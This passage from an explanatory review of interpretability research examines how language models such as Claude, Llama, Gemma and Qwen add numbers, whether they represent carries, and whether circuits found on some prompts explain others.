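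The clearest case is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the publication year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so with one volume a year the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The attribution graph contains five recognisable features from the simple sums. They work together with two groups of features about the journal, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in a year ending in 0. The model again combines a rough size with a last digit, although neither 1959 nor 1960 appears in the prompt.

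Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the 6+9 lookup with the one for 9+9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the expected last digit because 9+9 = 18. This result is more convincing than the answers of 98 and 91 for 36+59, because we can predict which digit an activated lookup should produce, but not what will replace an operand's digit when it is suppressed. The lookup acted mostly through the sum features and had only a weak direct effect on the answer.

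The citation uses the same numbers as the original sum, 36 and 59, so the swap shows that Claude reuses the lookup in a different context but does not show that it adds other numbers in the same way. The two tables use other numbers, but Lindsey and colleagues report only that the feature is active there. They also do not explain how Claude recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition.

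The same addition lookup can provide either the final answer or an intermediate value. For "(4 + 5) * 3", Claude correctly gives 27. The graph contains features for 4+5 that by default promote the answer 9. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the 4+5 features also activate a part of the graph that uses the 9 to reach 27.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for 36+59 in an ordinary conversation and then asked how it got 95. Claude described the school method, including carrying the 1. But the graph for its answer of 95 had the same kinds of input, "add", lookup and sum features as the graph for the bare sum. The researchers think Claude learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no access to its own method. Claude's description is therefore poor evidence of how it calculated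 the sum, although it correctly describes how a person could.

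## What happens to the carry in pretrained models

None of the steps traced in Claude for 36+59 is a carry. Column addition requires a carry for this sum, and the small transformers that add accurately have parts that matter only when a column receives one. Either Claude computes the carry somewhere the graph does not show, or its method does not need one.

### How an estimate can absorb the carry

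Column addition splits the total of the last digits into a digit to write down and a ten to carry. Estimating the whole sum doesn't require this split. For 36+59, the 15 from the last digits makes the estimate larger, so "about 92" already includes the extra ten. The model therefore never needs a quantity that is 1 when there is a carry and 0 when there is none.

If this account is right, 36+52 would follow the same plan with a different lookup and different size features. This is an inference from the trace of 36+59, not a result of tracing 36+52.

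In the small transformers, 6+9, 7+8 and 9+9 all feed a common part that 6+2 and 1+4 do not. A pretrained model without such a part would still use different lookups for 6+9, which has a carry, and 6+2, which does not, because any two sums with different last digits use different lookups. The evidence on whether pretrained models have a common part for carries comes from open models, whose activations anyone can inspect and change.

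### Neuron groups for each digit

In August 2025, Tanja Baeumel and colleagues at the German Research Center for AI reported in *Modular Arithmetic* that separate groups of MLP neurons produce the hundreds, tens and last digit of a sum. They recorded activations on 1,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, none with a carry, and scored each neuron for each column. A neuron scores high if its activation differs between sums with different digit pairs in that column, such as 7+1 and 2+4, but stays similar when the pair is the same. Neurons above a threshold form the group for that column.

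About 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belong to one of these groups, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5 per cent to reproduce the model's answers. The score measures what a neuron responds to, not how much it affects the answer.

To test the effect, Baeumel and colleagues patched one group at a time. While the model worked on 347+231 = 578, they gave the last-digit neurons the activations they have on 261+512 = 773. If the group controls only the last digit, the answer should change to 573. In 200 such pairs for each model, the answer changed to exactly the intended number at these rates:

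| Model | Last digit patched | Tens patched | Hundreds patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The groups evidently have a good deal of control over their own digits, but they are not fully separate. When the researchers patched the last-digit group in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the intended answer rose by 31 percentage points. The probability of an answer with both its tens digit and its last digit from the other sum also rose, by 11 points.

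### Does the carry travel with the last digit?

All these sums avoid carries, so Baeumel and colleagues ran a further test on Llama 3 8B. The model again works on 347+231 = 578, but the patched activations for the last-digit group now come from 347+415 = 762, where 7+5 = 12 produces a carry. The answer should become 572 if the group determines only the last digit, or 582 if it also passes on the carry, which raises the tens digit by one.

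The probability of 572 rose the most, and that of 582 rose much less. The tens group behaved the same way. With activations from 347+482 = 829, where the tens column produces a carry, the model favoured 528 over 628.

The title of the paper's section on this test states that sums with carries use the same mechanisms, but the section concludes that separate mechanisms probably process the carry. The title applies to the last-digit group, which does the same job whether or not its column produces a carry and still supplies the 2 in 762. The conclusion applies to the extra ten, which must come from somewhere else.

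This result is partly due to how the researchers chose the groups, because they scored neurons only on sums without carries. A neuron that responds only to a carry would have had the same activation on all of them, so it could not have qualified. The test therefore shows that these groups do not pass on the carry, but it doesn't show which neurons do, or whether any neurons are dedicated to it.

The test also bears on the idea that the model picks the number nearest its estimate that has the right last digit. With an estimate of 578 and a new last digit of 2, the candidates are 572, which is 6 away, and 582, which is 4 away. This rule would give 582, even though nothing has passed on a carry. For other digits it would give the lower candidate. If all combinations of last digits that fit the test are equally common, the rule gives the lower and higher candidates equally often. A clear preference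 for answers like 572 therefore counts against the rule in Llama 3 8B and suggests that the tens digit has its own source, which already takes the original last digits into account.

### Looking one column ahead

Models with a separate token for each digit have a harder problem, because they write the hundreds digit before the others. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose that such models look only one column ahead. To write the hundreds digit, a model would add the hundreds digits and check the tens column for a carry. It would sort the tens column into the same three classes as Quirke and colleagues' small transformers, but it would lack their later step for resolving a possible carry. It would therefore have to guess whenever the tens digits add up to 9. The rule should fail on cascades such as 147+255 = 402, where the carry from 7+5 passes through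 a column that adds up to 9.

The researchers tested this with 100 sums of each kind. The models wrote the hundreds digit correctly in this percentage of cases:

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Carry into the tens only | 236+125 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Carry from the tens | 252+163 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
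| Tens add up to 9, with a carry from the last digits | 246+155 | 77 | 68 | 94 | 100 |
| Tens add up to 9, without one | 256+142 | 71 | 75 | 80 | 100 |

Mistral and the two Gemma models, which have one token per digit, do worse on cascading carries, as the rule predicts, but make almost no errors on ordinary carries. Llama-3-8B, which has a single token for every three-digit number, gets the cascades right.

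But the three weaker models do better than the rule allows. A model with no information about the last column could not tell the last two kinds of sum apart. If it assumed a carry in 30 per cent of them, for example, it would get about 30 per cent of one kind right and 70 per cent of the other. Whatever share it chose, its two accuracies would add up to about 100 per cent. They add up to 148 for Mistral, 143 for Gemma-2-2B and 174 for Gemma-2-9B, so all three must have some information about the last column when they write the hundreds digit.

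Gemma-2-9B, the largest of the three models, was also more accurate overall than the rule predicts. It reached 98.8 per cent, compared with 94.0 for Mistral and 92.2 for Gemma-2-2B. For random digits, the rule should get the hundreds digit right only 95 per cent of the time. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 97.4 per cent, but they treat all 19 possible totals of a column as equally likely. The most common total is 9, which 10 of the 100 digit pairs produce.

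Results from probes on the running vector are also consistent with the models having limited information. When Gemma-2-9B and Mistral were about to write the hundreds digit, a probe could recover the last digit of the answer less than 24 per cent of the time at every layer, compared with 10 per cent by chance. It recovered the tens digit considerably more often.

When one of the models wrongly starts the answer to 246+155 = 401 with a 3, it tends to write 391. A column method that lost the carry into the hundreds would give 301. The answer 391 is the closest number to 401 that starts with 3 and ends in 1, which suggests that the model still uses a rough estimate of the sum. When it wrongly starts the answer to 256+142 = 398 with a 4, it tends to write 400, which is also close to the right sum but has the wrong last digit.

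### Carries across a token boundary

Llama-3's success with three-digit cascades does not extend to longer numbers. The model splits a six-digit number into two three-digit tokens, so it has to write the first three digits of the answer before the last three. In tests by Baeumel and colleagues, Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right in 79 per cent of sums without carries, 67 per cent of sums in which the hundreds column passes a carry to the thousands, and 48 per cent of cascades, in which that carry starts in the tens and passes through a hundreds column that adds up to 9. Llama-3-8B also did worst on cascades. The larger model's errors on sums without carries show that it had other difficulties as well.

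They also looked for the part of Gemma 2 9B that passes a carry to the next column. They again used 347+231 = 578 and 347+482 = 829, and patched the group of neurons for the tens digit in layers 28 to 31. The probability that the model would start its answer with a 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of a 6 rose by 48.8 points. The patch therefore raised the original first digit by one, as a carry should, instead of copying the 8 from the other sum.

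In Llama 3 8B, the same kind of patch with the same two sums had the opposite result, favouring 528 over 628. A likely reason is that Gemma is about to write only the hundreds digit, which the tens column can affect only through its carry. Llama has to produce all three digits together, so its tens group must supply the tens digit.

### A carry read off a continuous quantity

Models may make errors on cascades because they look at too few digits to the right. Wen and colleagues suggest another explanation in *The Shape of Addition*. They tested Qwen3-4B, which uses one token per digit, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. With three numbers, the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2.

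In a two-dimensional map of the last layer's running vectors, taken mostly at a digit in the middle of the answer, the problems form ten clusters, one for each digit the model is about to write. Each cluster is divided further by the carry into the column, so a 3 from a column sum of 3 with no carry is separate from a 3 from a column sum of 2 plus a carry of 1. Correct answers lie mostly inside these groups, and errors mostly in the sparse regions between them.

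To explain the errors, Wen and colleagues define a "carry potential". If r₁ is the raw sum of the next column to the right, r₂ that of the column after it, and so on, then

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

and the true carry is the whole-number part of Φ. So Φ is the size of everything to the right of a digit, measured in units of that digit's column. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and rounds the result down. If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of a wrong carry is

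P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Errors should therefore be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare halfway between two of them. The observed error rates follow this pattern. The best fit has σ at about 0.05 and accounts for 80 per cent of the variation.

Applying the formula to the sums discussed so far gives the error rates below. These rates are only illustrative, because the value of σ comes from one model and much longer sums.

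| Sum | Digit to write | Φ | Carry | Chance of error if σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36+59 | Tens | 1.5 | 1 | Practically 0 |
| 36+52 | Tens | 0.8 | 0 | About 0.003% |
| 147+255 | Hundreds | 1.02 | 1 | 34% |
| 256+142 | Hundreds | 0.98 | 0 | 34% |

On this account, cascades are hard because they put Φ close to a whole number. The one-column rule treats all sums whose tens digits add up to 9 alike, whereas the carry potential predicts far more errors when Φ is 0.99 than when it is 0.91. An error rate that varies with Φ in this way would also explain why Mistral and Gemma do better than guessing.

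The carry and the estimate are then no longer alternatives, because the model gets the carry by estimating the sum of the digits to the right and rounding it down to a multiple of ten. The sum 36+59 is the easiest possible case because 6+9 is 15, exactly halfway between 10 and 20, so a small error in the estimate doesn't change the carry.

### How far the geometry explains the computation

Wen and colleagues support this with two experiments. In the first, they moved vectors in the last layer along the line between two groups with the same column sum, from a written 4 with a carry of 1 to a written 5 with a carry of 2. The written digit changed from 4 to 5, and vectors that started near the boundary had to be moved less far. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the groups in the last layer differ mainly in the digit the model is about to write. Moving a vector towards the group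 for 5 would make a 5 more likely even if the model did not represent the carry.

In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote 86.3 per cent of the digits correctly. To find the source of the errors, the researchers trained one probe to read the column's own sum and another to read Φ, then calculated the digit from the two readings. The calculated digits were correct 86.7 per cent of the time. Replacing the reading of Φ with the true carry raised this to 96.0 per cent, while replacing the reading of the column sum with the true sum raised it only to 90.5 per cent. The column sum is therefore mostly accurate, and the estimate of the carry is the main source of error.

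The evidence consists of maps, probes and changes in the last layer, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not found the underlying circuit. They expect that models with several digits per token have a similar geometry and that the carry is harder to separate from the rest, but they did not test this.

### When carries and digits become readable

For models that read a whole number as one token, two studies follow the computation layer by layer. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, always at the last position of the prompt. The order in which information became readable was:

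1. The form of the problem, such as whether both operands are the same number, was almost perfectly readable by layer 14 even for four-digit numbers.
2. The carries in each column became easier to read from about layer 14 and were almost perfectly readable by layer 19.
3. The sum itself became readable over nearly the same range, with a sharp rise around layer 16 and almost perfect accuracy from layer 19.
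4. The separate digits of the sum reached high accuracy only after about layer 28.

The right answer first became the model's top choice between layers 23 and 31. The carries and the sum reached full accuracy at the same layer, and the separate digits came last. Yan sees this order as a sign of step-by-step computation, but if the model used the carries to calculate the sum, we would expect them to be ready clearly earlier. Getting the digits last is also the reverse of column addition.

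A more basic difficulty is that once both operands have reached the last position, a linear probe may be able to compute the carry itself, whether or not the model does. The probe adds up a contribution from each operand and compares the total with a threshold, and a carry out of the last column occurs when a₀ + b₀ is at least 10. The parallelogram constraint, which prevents a single step from detecting "the sum ends in 5", does not apply here. Yan accepts that the probes cannot show what the model uses.

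In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) intervened on the base version of the same model. Copying the whole vector at the last position from one three-digit sum to another had no effect on the answer up to layer 16. From layer 17 on, the model always gave the answer to the sum the vector came from. Switching off all attention from layer 18 on left accuracy at 99.9 per cent or more, whereas switching it off from layer 17 reduced accuracy to almost zero. So by about layer 17, everything the model needs is at the last position, and MLP layers do the remaining computation.

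In these later layers, Yan can edit single digits of the answer. To change 423 to 453, Yan subtracts a direction for "tens digit 2" and adds one for "tens digit 5". This works if the directions come from other sums with the same hundreds digit, but mostly fails if the hundreds digit is different. A rotation calculated for the new hundreds digit largely restores the effect, while a random rotation does not. The same holds for the last digit when the tens digit changes.

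Edits can therefore control digits in Llama 3 8B, but the digits are not independent. At layer 17, the directions for the total of the last column (0 to 18) are very similar across different tens digits, with an average cosine of 0.94, where 1 would mean identical directions. By layer 28, the average has fallen to 0.41. A strict division into separate groups for each digit does not predict this dependence on the neighbouring digit. The edits change digits of the finished sum, so they do not show how the model handled the carry while computing it.

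### Attempts to swap the carry

A direct test for a carry is to change it and see whether the tens digit changes too. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues that compares interpretability methods, includes this test for two-digit sums. While a model works on 17+25 = 42, the experimenter takes the part of its internal state thought to hold the carry and replaces it with the same part from 30+47, which has no carry. If that part does hold the carry, the answer should become 32.

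Nobody knows in advance where a carry would be, so the benchmark uses distributed alignment search, which learns which directions of the running vector to swap so that the answers match the predictions as often as possible. At the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, it succeeded in 65 per cent of cases. Some of these successes would occur even if the swap had no effect, because in about half of the randomly chosen pairs the carry is the same and the answer should not change. In Gemma-2 2B, the results were at chance. On multiple-choice questions, the same method succeeded in 84 to 100 per cent of cases at the best layers of both models, for both the position of the right option and the option itself.

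Mueller and colleagues conclude that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that swapping directions cannot capture. A follow-up contest gives some support to the second possibility. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-linear methods located variables substantially better overall.

More flexible methods have their own problem, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show with this task in *Parasite Features*. They gave the search slightly more freedom by adding a linear transformation of two dimensions to the usual rotation. The search then found a "carry" in Llama-3.1 8B that gave the predicted answers across many layers when swapped, for example turning 27+64 = 91 into 81.

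But the search had combined two unrelated directions rather than finding a carry that the model uses. One direction separates sums with a carry from sums without one, but moving along it does not change the answer. The other raises or lowers the answer by ten, although the two kinds of sum do not differ along it. The learned transformation turned a difference along the first direction into a change along the second, a link that does not exist in the model. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

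They also found that the same trick could make the presence of a carry change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no method of addition requires. When they removed both directions at layer 20, where the swap worked best, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1. This is not quite proof, because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but removing a carry that the model relied on should have reduced accuracy more.

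*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports a similar obstacle in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model that can write out its steps. Probes read the carries well. Dalton then chose 64 pairs of problems in which a different carry should change only one digit of the answer. Distributed alignment search produced the complete predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of cases after the first stage of the model's post-training and in 12.5 per cent after the last. In a separate test, replacing the activations just before the model's written calculation of the column never produced the predicted answer. Dalton notes that these failures may be due to the location or method chosen rather than the lack of a carry.

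### Why the findings differ

These studies differ in so many respects that few of their results contradict one another directly:

| Study | Model | Digits per number token | Sums | Main method | Result for the carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Modular Arithmetic* | Llama 3 8B | Up to 3 | Two 3-digit numbers | Patching neuron groups | Does not travel with the digit |
| *The Lookahead Limitation* | Gemma 2 9B | 1 | Two 3-digit numbers | Patching neuron groups | Travels from the tens to the hundreds |
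| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 1 | Three 10-digit numbers | Maps and probes | Follows a continuous quantity |
| Yan (2025) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Up to 3 | Two 3-digit numbers | Probes | Readable by layer 19 |
| *MIB* | Llama-3.1 8B | Up to 3 | Two 2-digit numbers | Learned swaps | Weak signs at best |
| Sutter and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | Up to 3 | Two 2-digit numbers | Looser swaps, ablation | Apparent carry is spurious |

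Token format probably explains the sharpest conflict, which is between the two patching studies. A model that writes one digit at a time needs the carry into each digit before writing it, so a component that supplies the carry is useful. This component is less necessary when a model writes the whole sum at once, because an estimate of the sum can already include the carry. Llama 3's trouble with six-digit cascades fits this explanation, because there the carry has to cross from one token to another. But Gemma and Llama also differ in other ways, and Gemma-2 2B showed no sign of a carry in the swapping test even though it uses one token per digit.

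The length of the numbers matters for a similar reason. An estimate is unlikely to be precise enough to determine a ten-digit sum, so the model needs something that functions as a carry at each digit, even if it computes this by rounding a continuous quantity.

Probes regularly detect a carry in pretrained models, but swapping activations mostly fails to isolate one. Both results would follow if the model absorbed the carry instead of storing it as a separate value. A probe could still read the carry, because the operands and the sum together determine it, but a swap would have nothing separate to exchange. A carry spread over many directions, or stored in a curved shape, would produce much the same results.

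Of the models in these tests, Llama-3.1 8B adding two-digit numbers is the closest match to Claude adding 36+59, since it also reads each operand as one token and writes the answer in one step. No one has found a usable carry in Llama on these sums. This makes it more likely that 36+52 and 36+59 differ in Claude by their lookups and size features than by a part that only carry sums need. However, the evidence comes from a much smaller set of experiments than the trace, and none of them were run on Claude.

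## Tests of whether a circuit found on some prompts explains others

Looking for a carry is one way to find out whether 36+59 and 36+52 depend on the same mechanism. A more general way is to find a circuit on one group of prompts and test how well it works on another. Several research groups have done this since 2024, but they grouped prompts by number length, wording or task, and none separated sums with a carry from sums without one.

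### Attention heads for short and long numbers

*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024) tested whether Gemma-2-2b adds short and long numbers in the same way. The model reads and writes numbers digit by digit. The researchers sorted sums into 64 classes by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and used 1,000 prompts per class. They measured how much an attention head matters with activation patching, restoring the head's original output while the model worked on a different sum from the same class.

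The important heads differed between three groups of sums:

- When both operands have the same length, as in 36+59, most of the important heads are in layers 14 to 17, with some in layers 5 and 8.
- When one operand has a single digit, as in 36+9, there are peaks in both the early and the late layers. More heads matter if the longer number comes second.
- For other mixed lengths, such as 136+59, the important heads are scattered across the network and include many from the other two groups.

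Sun and colleagues had expected these groups because the model's accuracy changed sharply between them. Sums of two one-digit numbers had their own pattern, which the researchers suspect reflects memorised answers. They call the differences "algorithmic phase transitions" and suggest that such changes of strategy may help explain why language models generalise poorly in arithmetic.

But a model could add numbers of all lengths by one method and still need different heads to fetch the digits. Gemma has to bring together the digits of each column, and the distance between those digits depends on the length of the operands. For example, the operands' last digits are one token closer together in 36+9 than in 36+59.

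Sun and colleagues compared only attention heads because they assumed that MLP layers mainly store facts. But in GPT-J and Llama, the MLP layers do most of the arithmetic. The study also doesn't measure the difference between 36+59 and 36+52, because both sums belong to the same class and the results are averages over each class.

### Layers recur from prompt to prompt, but most neurons do not

How much a circuit varies between prompts depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, one of them addition. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated the importance of every part of the model and kept the top 10 per cent as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit then consists of all parts that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. Their measure of consistency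 is

reuse = average over prompts of |task circuit ∩ prompt circuit| / |prompt circuit|,

where the vertical bars stand for the number of parts. A reuse of 100 per cent would mean that every prompt circuit lies entirely within the task circuit.

They also measured how specific a circuit is to its task. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is off, minus the average loss when another task's circuit is off. The results depend strongly on what counts as a part:

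| Parts | Number in a model | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 234 to 1,188 | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 229,376 to 350,208 | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

So the same heads and layers recur in most prompts of a task, but other tasks depend on them almost as much. Neurons are far more specific to a task, but few recur from prompt to prompt. A second method of estimating importance gave the same pattern.

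A model could use a single method for addition even if its circuits for different prompts share few neurons. Nikankin and colleagues had found that the important neurons vary with the operands. A neuron for results ending in 5 is relevant to only about a tenth of all sums, so it would rarely appear in half of the prompt circuits. The same is true of a neuron for results between 90 and 120 if the sums cover a wide range. Requiring a neuron to appear in half of the circuits therefore removes the neurons that distinguish one sum from another.

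For addition, switching off the neurons that remain lowered accuracy more than switching off an equal number of random neurons. Sums thus appear to share a small set of neurons, and each sum also uses some neurons of its own.

Addition was also the only task with larger components that clearly contributed more to it than to the other tasks. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with only the heads and MLP layers that appear in every prompt circuit of a task, then picked out those in addition's circuit that were missing from another task's circuit. Switching these off removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition but only 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, switching off the equivalent components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

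These components were important for all 1,000 sums. If the operands were random, many of those sums had a carry and many did not, so both kinds depend on the same heads and layers. But each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and the model may use different ones for sums with a carry than for sums without one.

Li and Subramani also built circuits in Gemma-2-2B from learned features, which are similar to the units in Claude's attribution graphs. These circuits were only slightly more consistent than circuits made of neurons. An attribution graph for another sum would probably also contain many different features, even if Claude used the same method for both sums.

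### Addition circuits that work on other wordings

Counting the parts that two circuits have in common does not show whether one circuit can replace the other. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this directly. They created 32 variants of four tasks and searched for a circuit on 600 prompts of each variant. They kept the most important 5 per cent of the connections between heads and MLP layers, then ran each circuit on 200 new prompts of its own variant and on prompts of related variants. The loss from using the circuit for variant i on variant j is

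shortfall(i → j) = F(circuit j on prompts j) − F(circuit i on prompts j),

where F is faithfulness. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than the difference they would expect from the choice of test prompts alone. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out who receives an object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
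| Remembering which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In one of the large failures, the prompt gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of eight boxes and their contents. The circuit found on questions about the third box reached a faithfulness of 0.39 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on the eighth-box questions themselves. The eighth-box circuit also failed on questions about the third box, though by a smaller margin. The two sets of questions differ only in the position of the answer in the list, so a seemingly minor change to a prompt can greatly affect how well a circuit transfers.

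Circuits for addition, by contrast, transferred well between variants of the prompt. Rai and colleagues tested addition only in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because the other two models solved too few sums. They compared sums of two numbers with sums of three, symbols such as "10 + 50 =" with a question in words, and three wordings of the question with one another. No pair of variants failed in both directions, and two pairs failed in one direction. Every transferred circuit, including those that failed, came within about 0.03 of the faithfulness of the circuit found on the target variant. Such small shortfalls could count as failures only because the results for addition varied so little.

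The circuit found on sums of two numbers was as faithful on sums of three numbers as the circuit found on those sums. This is strong evidence against the idea that each change to an addition prompt brings in a new mechanism. On paper, a third number changes the calculation more than a carry does. Expecting a circuit found on 36+52 to fail on 36+59, which has a carry, therefore requires a specific reason to think that carries are different.

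The test did not include carrying as a variant, so it could have missed a separate carry mechanism. If the prompts for each variant included sums with and without a carry, each circuit could contain the parts for both kinds of sum and would then also work on the other variants.

Rai and colleagues show how easily this can happen. They searched for a single circuit on a mixture of addition prompts and box prompts:

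| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks hardly work on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit works on both, and 98 per cent of its connections also appear in at least one of the separate circuits. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful to a varied set of prompts because it combines several mechanisms. But with a cruder estimate of importance, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks reached 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on boxes.

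A circuit made of whole layers can also miss differences between prompts. A change from a lookup for 6+9 to one for 6+2, for example, could take place inside a single MLP layer. The measure of faithfulness may also be too lenient. It compares the score of the correct sum with the scores of the other numbers from 0 to 999. If it averages over those numbers, a circuit that often confuses 95 with 85 could still do well, because the correct sum would score far above nearly all the others.

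### Why overlap is a poor guide

The addition circuits worked on one another's prompts even though many of their connections differed. To compare two circuits A and B, Rai and colleagues used the Jaccard index,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. It was 0.36 between sums of two and three numbers and 0.35 between symbols and words. If two circuits are the same size, the proportion of connections they have in common is 2J / (1 + J), so a value of 0.35 means that about half of the connections are the same.

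That is far more than the 0.026 expected for random circuits, but less than the 0.58 between circuits from two halves of the same set of prompts. It is also no higher than in the pairs that failed both ways, where J ranged from 0.30 to 0.48.

Rai and colleagues also grouped individual prompts by which connections mattered most for them, without using the variant labels. In Llama, sums of two numbers, sums of three numbers and sums in words fell into separate groups. But the circuits work on one another's prompts, so the separate groups don't necessarily mean that the model has three ways of adding.

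Bayat Makou and colleagues studied how such differences arise, using a task in which the calculation should stay the same. The model sees a sequence of words, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and has to copy the next word. The researchers changed only how common the words were in the model's training text. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three samples of prompts for each of four levels of word frequency and for a mixed control.

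The circuits for rare and common words differed, but circuits for the same frequency level differed almost as much. In the largest model, the average overlap between circuits (Jaccard index) was 0.385 within a level and 0.366 between levels. Only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same level. Yet circuits from different samples performed almost equally well on one another's test prompts.

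To see what the differing connections do, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appear at every level and added those found at only one. The added connections improved accuracy on the other levels by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the level where they were found. Connections found only for rare words therefore help almost as much with common ones. In all models except the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to nearly match the full circuits' accuracy.

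They attribute this to the model having several interchangeable routes for the same information. The search removes connections one at a time, and small differences between prompts can determine which route it keeps. To check that their tests can detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised word after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different parts, and the circuit tests also found the difference.

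The result undermines any argument that different circuits must mean different mechanisms, including the one about sums of different lengths in Gemma. But it doesn't establish that all sums use the same mechanism, because copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, whereas 36+59 requires a carry that 36+52 does not. The copying circuits also consist of connections between whole components, so the study could not detect different features being used inside one layer.

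### A common core in attribution graphs

Claude's trace consists of features, so attribution graphs from other prompts are a closer comparison. Palit, Draye and colleagues built such graphs for Gemma-2-2B in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), but traced a probe's reading instead of the next token. Each probe detects toxicity, sentiment, reasoning or truthfulness in a text. For each concept, they compared the graphs of 100 prompts. Much of a graph varied with the prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's reading appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

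Palit and colleagues describe this as many circuits with one core. The comparison is not a very strict test, because a model has a huge number of features and a random one will be missing from most graphs. It also measures only how often features are present, so it doesn't test whether the core would be enough on its own.

A feature can also recur because it responds to the kind of text. The most informative feature for sentiment was present in 87 of 100 cases but almost equally active on positive and negative reviews. Likewise, features in Claude's graph that only detect numbers would probably recur in every sum. A common core is therefore informative about addition only if it includes features that help determine the answer.

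### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Naganna and colleagues tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for a calculation when it is written as an equation, Python code or a word problem. For each format, they ranked the MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards by their effect on the answer. In Llama-3-8B, the overlap between the three formats was greatest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it fell when they included more. The formats are thus more likely to share the most important neurons than the less important ones.

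Naganna and colleagues then looked at calculations that a model solved in one format but not in another. At the answer position, they copied the activations of the common neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that the failures come from wrong activations in a common circuit, not from separate circuits for each format.

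The experiment shows that these neurons can produce the right answer in any format, but it is less clear that they calculate it. Yan found that copying the whole vector at the last position of Llama-3-8B from layer 17 onwards always transferred the answer. The neurons in the format experiment are from almost the same layers, so their activations may already contain most of the finished result. The original mistake could have happened earlier, such as when the model extracted the operands from a word problem.

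Earlier work that Naganna and colleagues cite supports this possibility. A small set of attention connections was found to bring the operands of simple sums to the last position, but these connections failed on word problems and code. Together, the two results suggest that format affects how a model finds the numbers more than how it adds them. The different heads for short and long numbers in Gemma could have a similar explanation.

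This is good evidence that a mechanism traced in a bare sum also matters in other contexts. But the repair uses a successful and a failed run with the same operands, so it compares 36+59 in symbols with 36+59 in words. Naganna and colleagues also copied activations from runs with different operands, but only as a control to test whether the repair depends on having the right numbers. This control doesn't test whether 36+59 and 36+52 use the same mechanism.

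Feucht and colleagues changed both the numbers and the subject by applying their addition probes to Llama's answers about hours, months and weekdays. To find the month six months after August, for example, one can add 8 and 6 to get 14, then subtract 12 to get 2, or February. Llama represents intermediate sums such as this 14 as it does in ordinary addition. Unlike the other experiments, this one transfers a representation of the sum, not a complete circuit, but it shows that Llama's representation of a sum is not limited to prompts that look like arithmetic.

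### Parts, methods and measured circuits

These experiments measure three things that can vary independently: which parts of the network a prompt uses, the method those parts carry out, and the circuit researchers get when they look for those parts.

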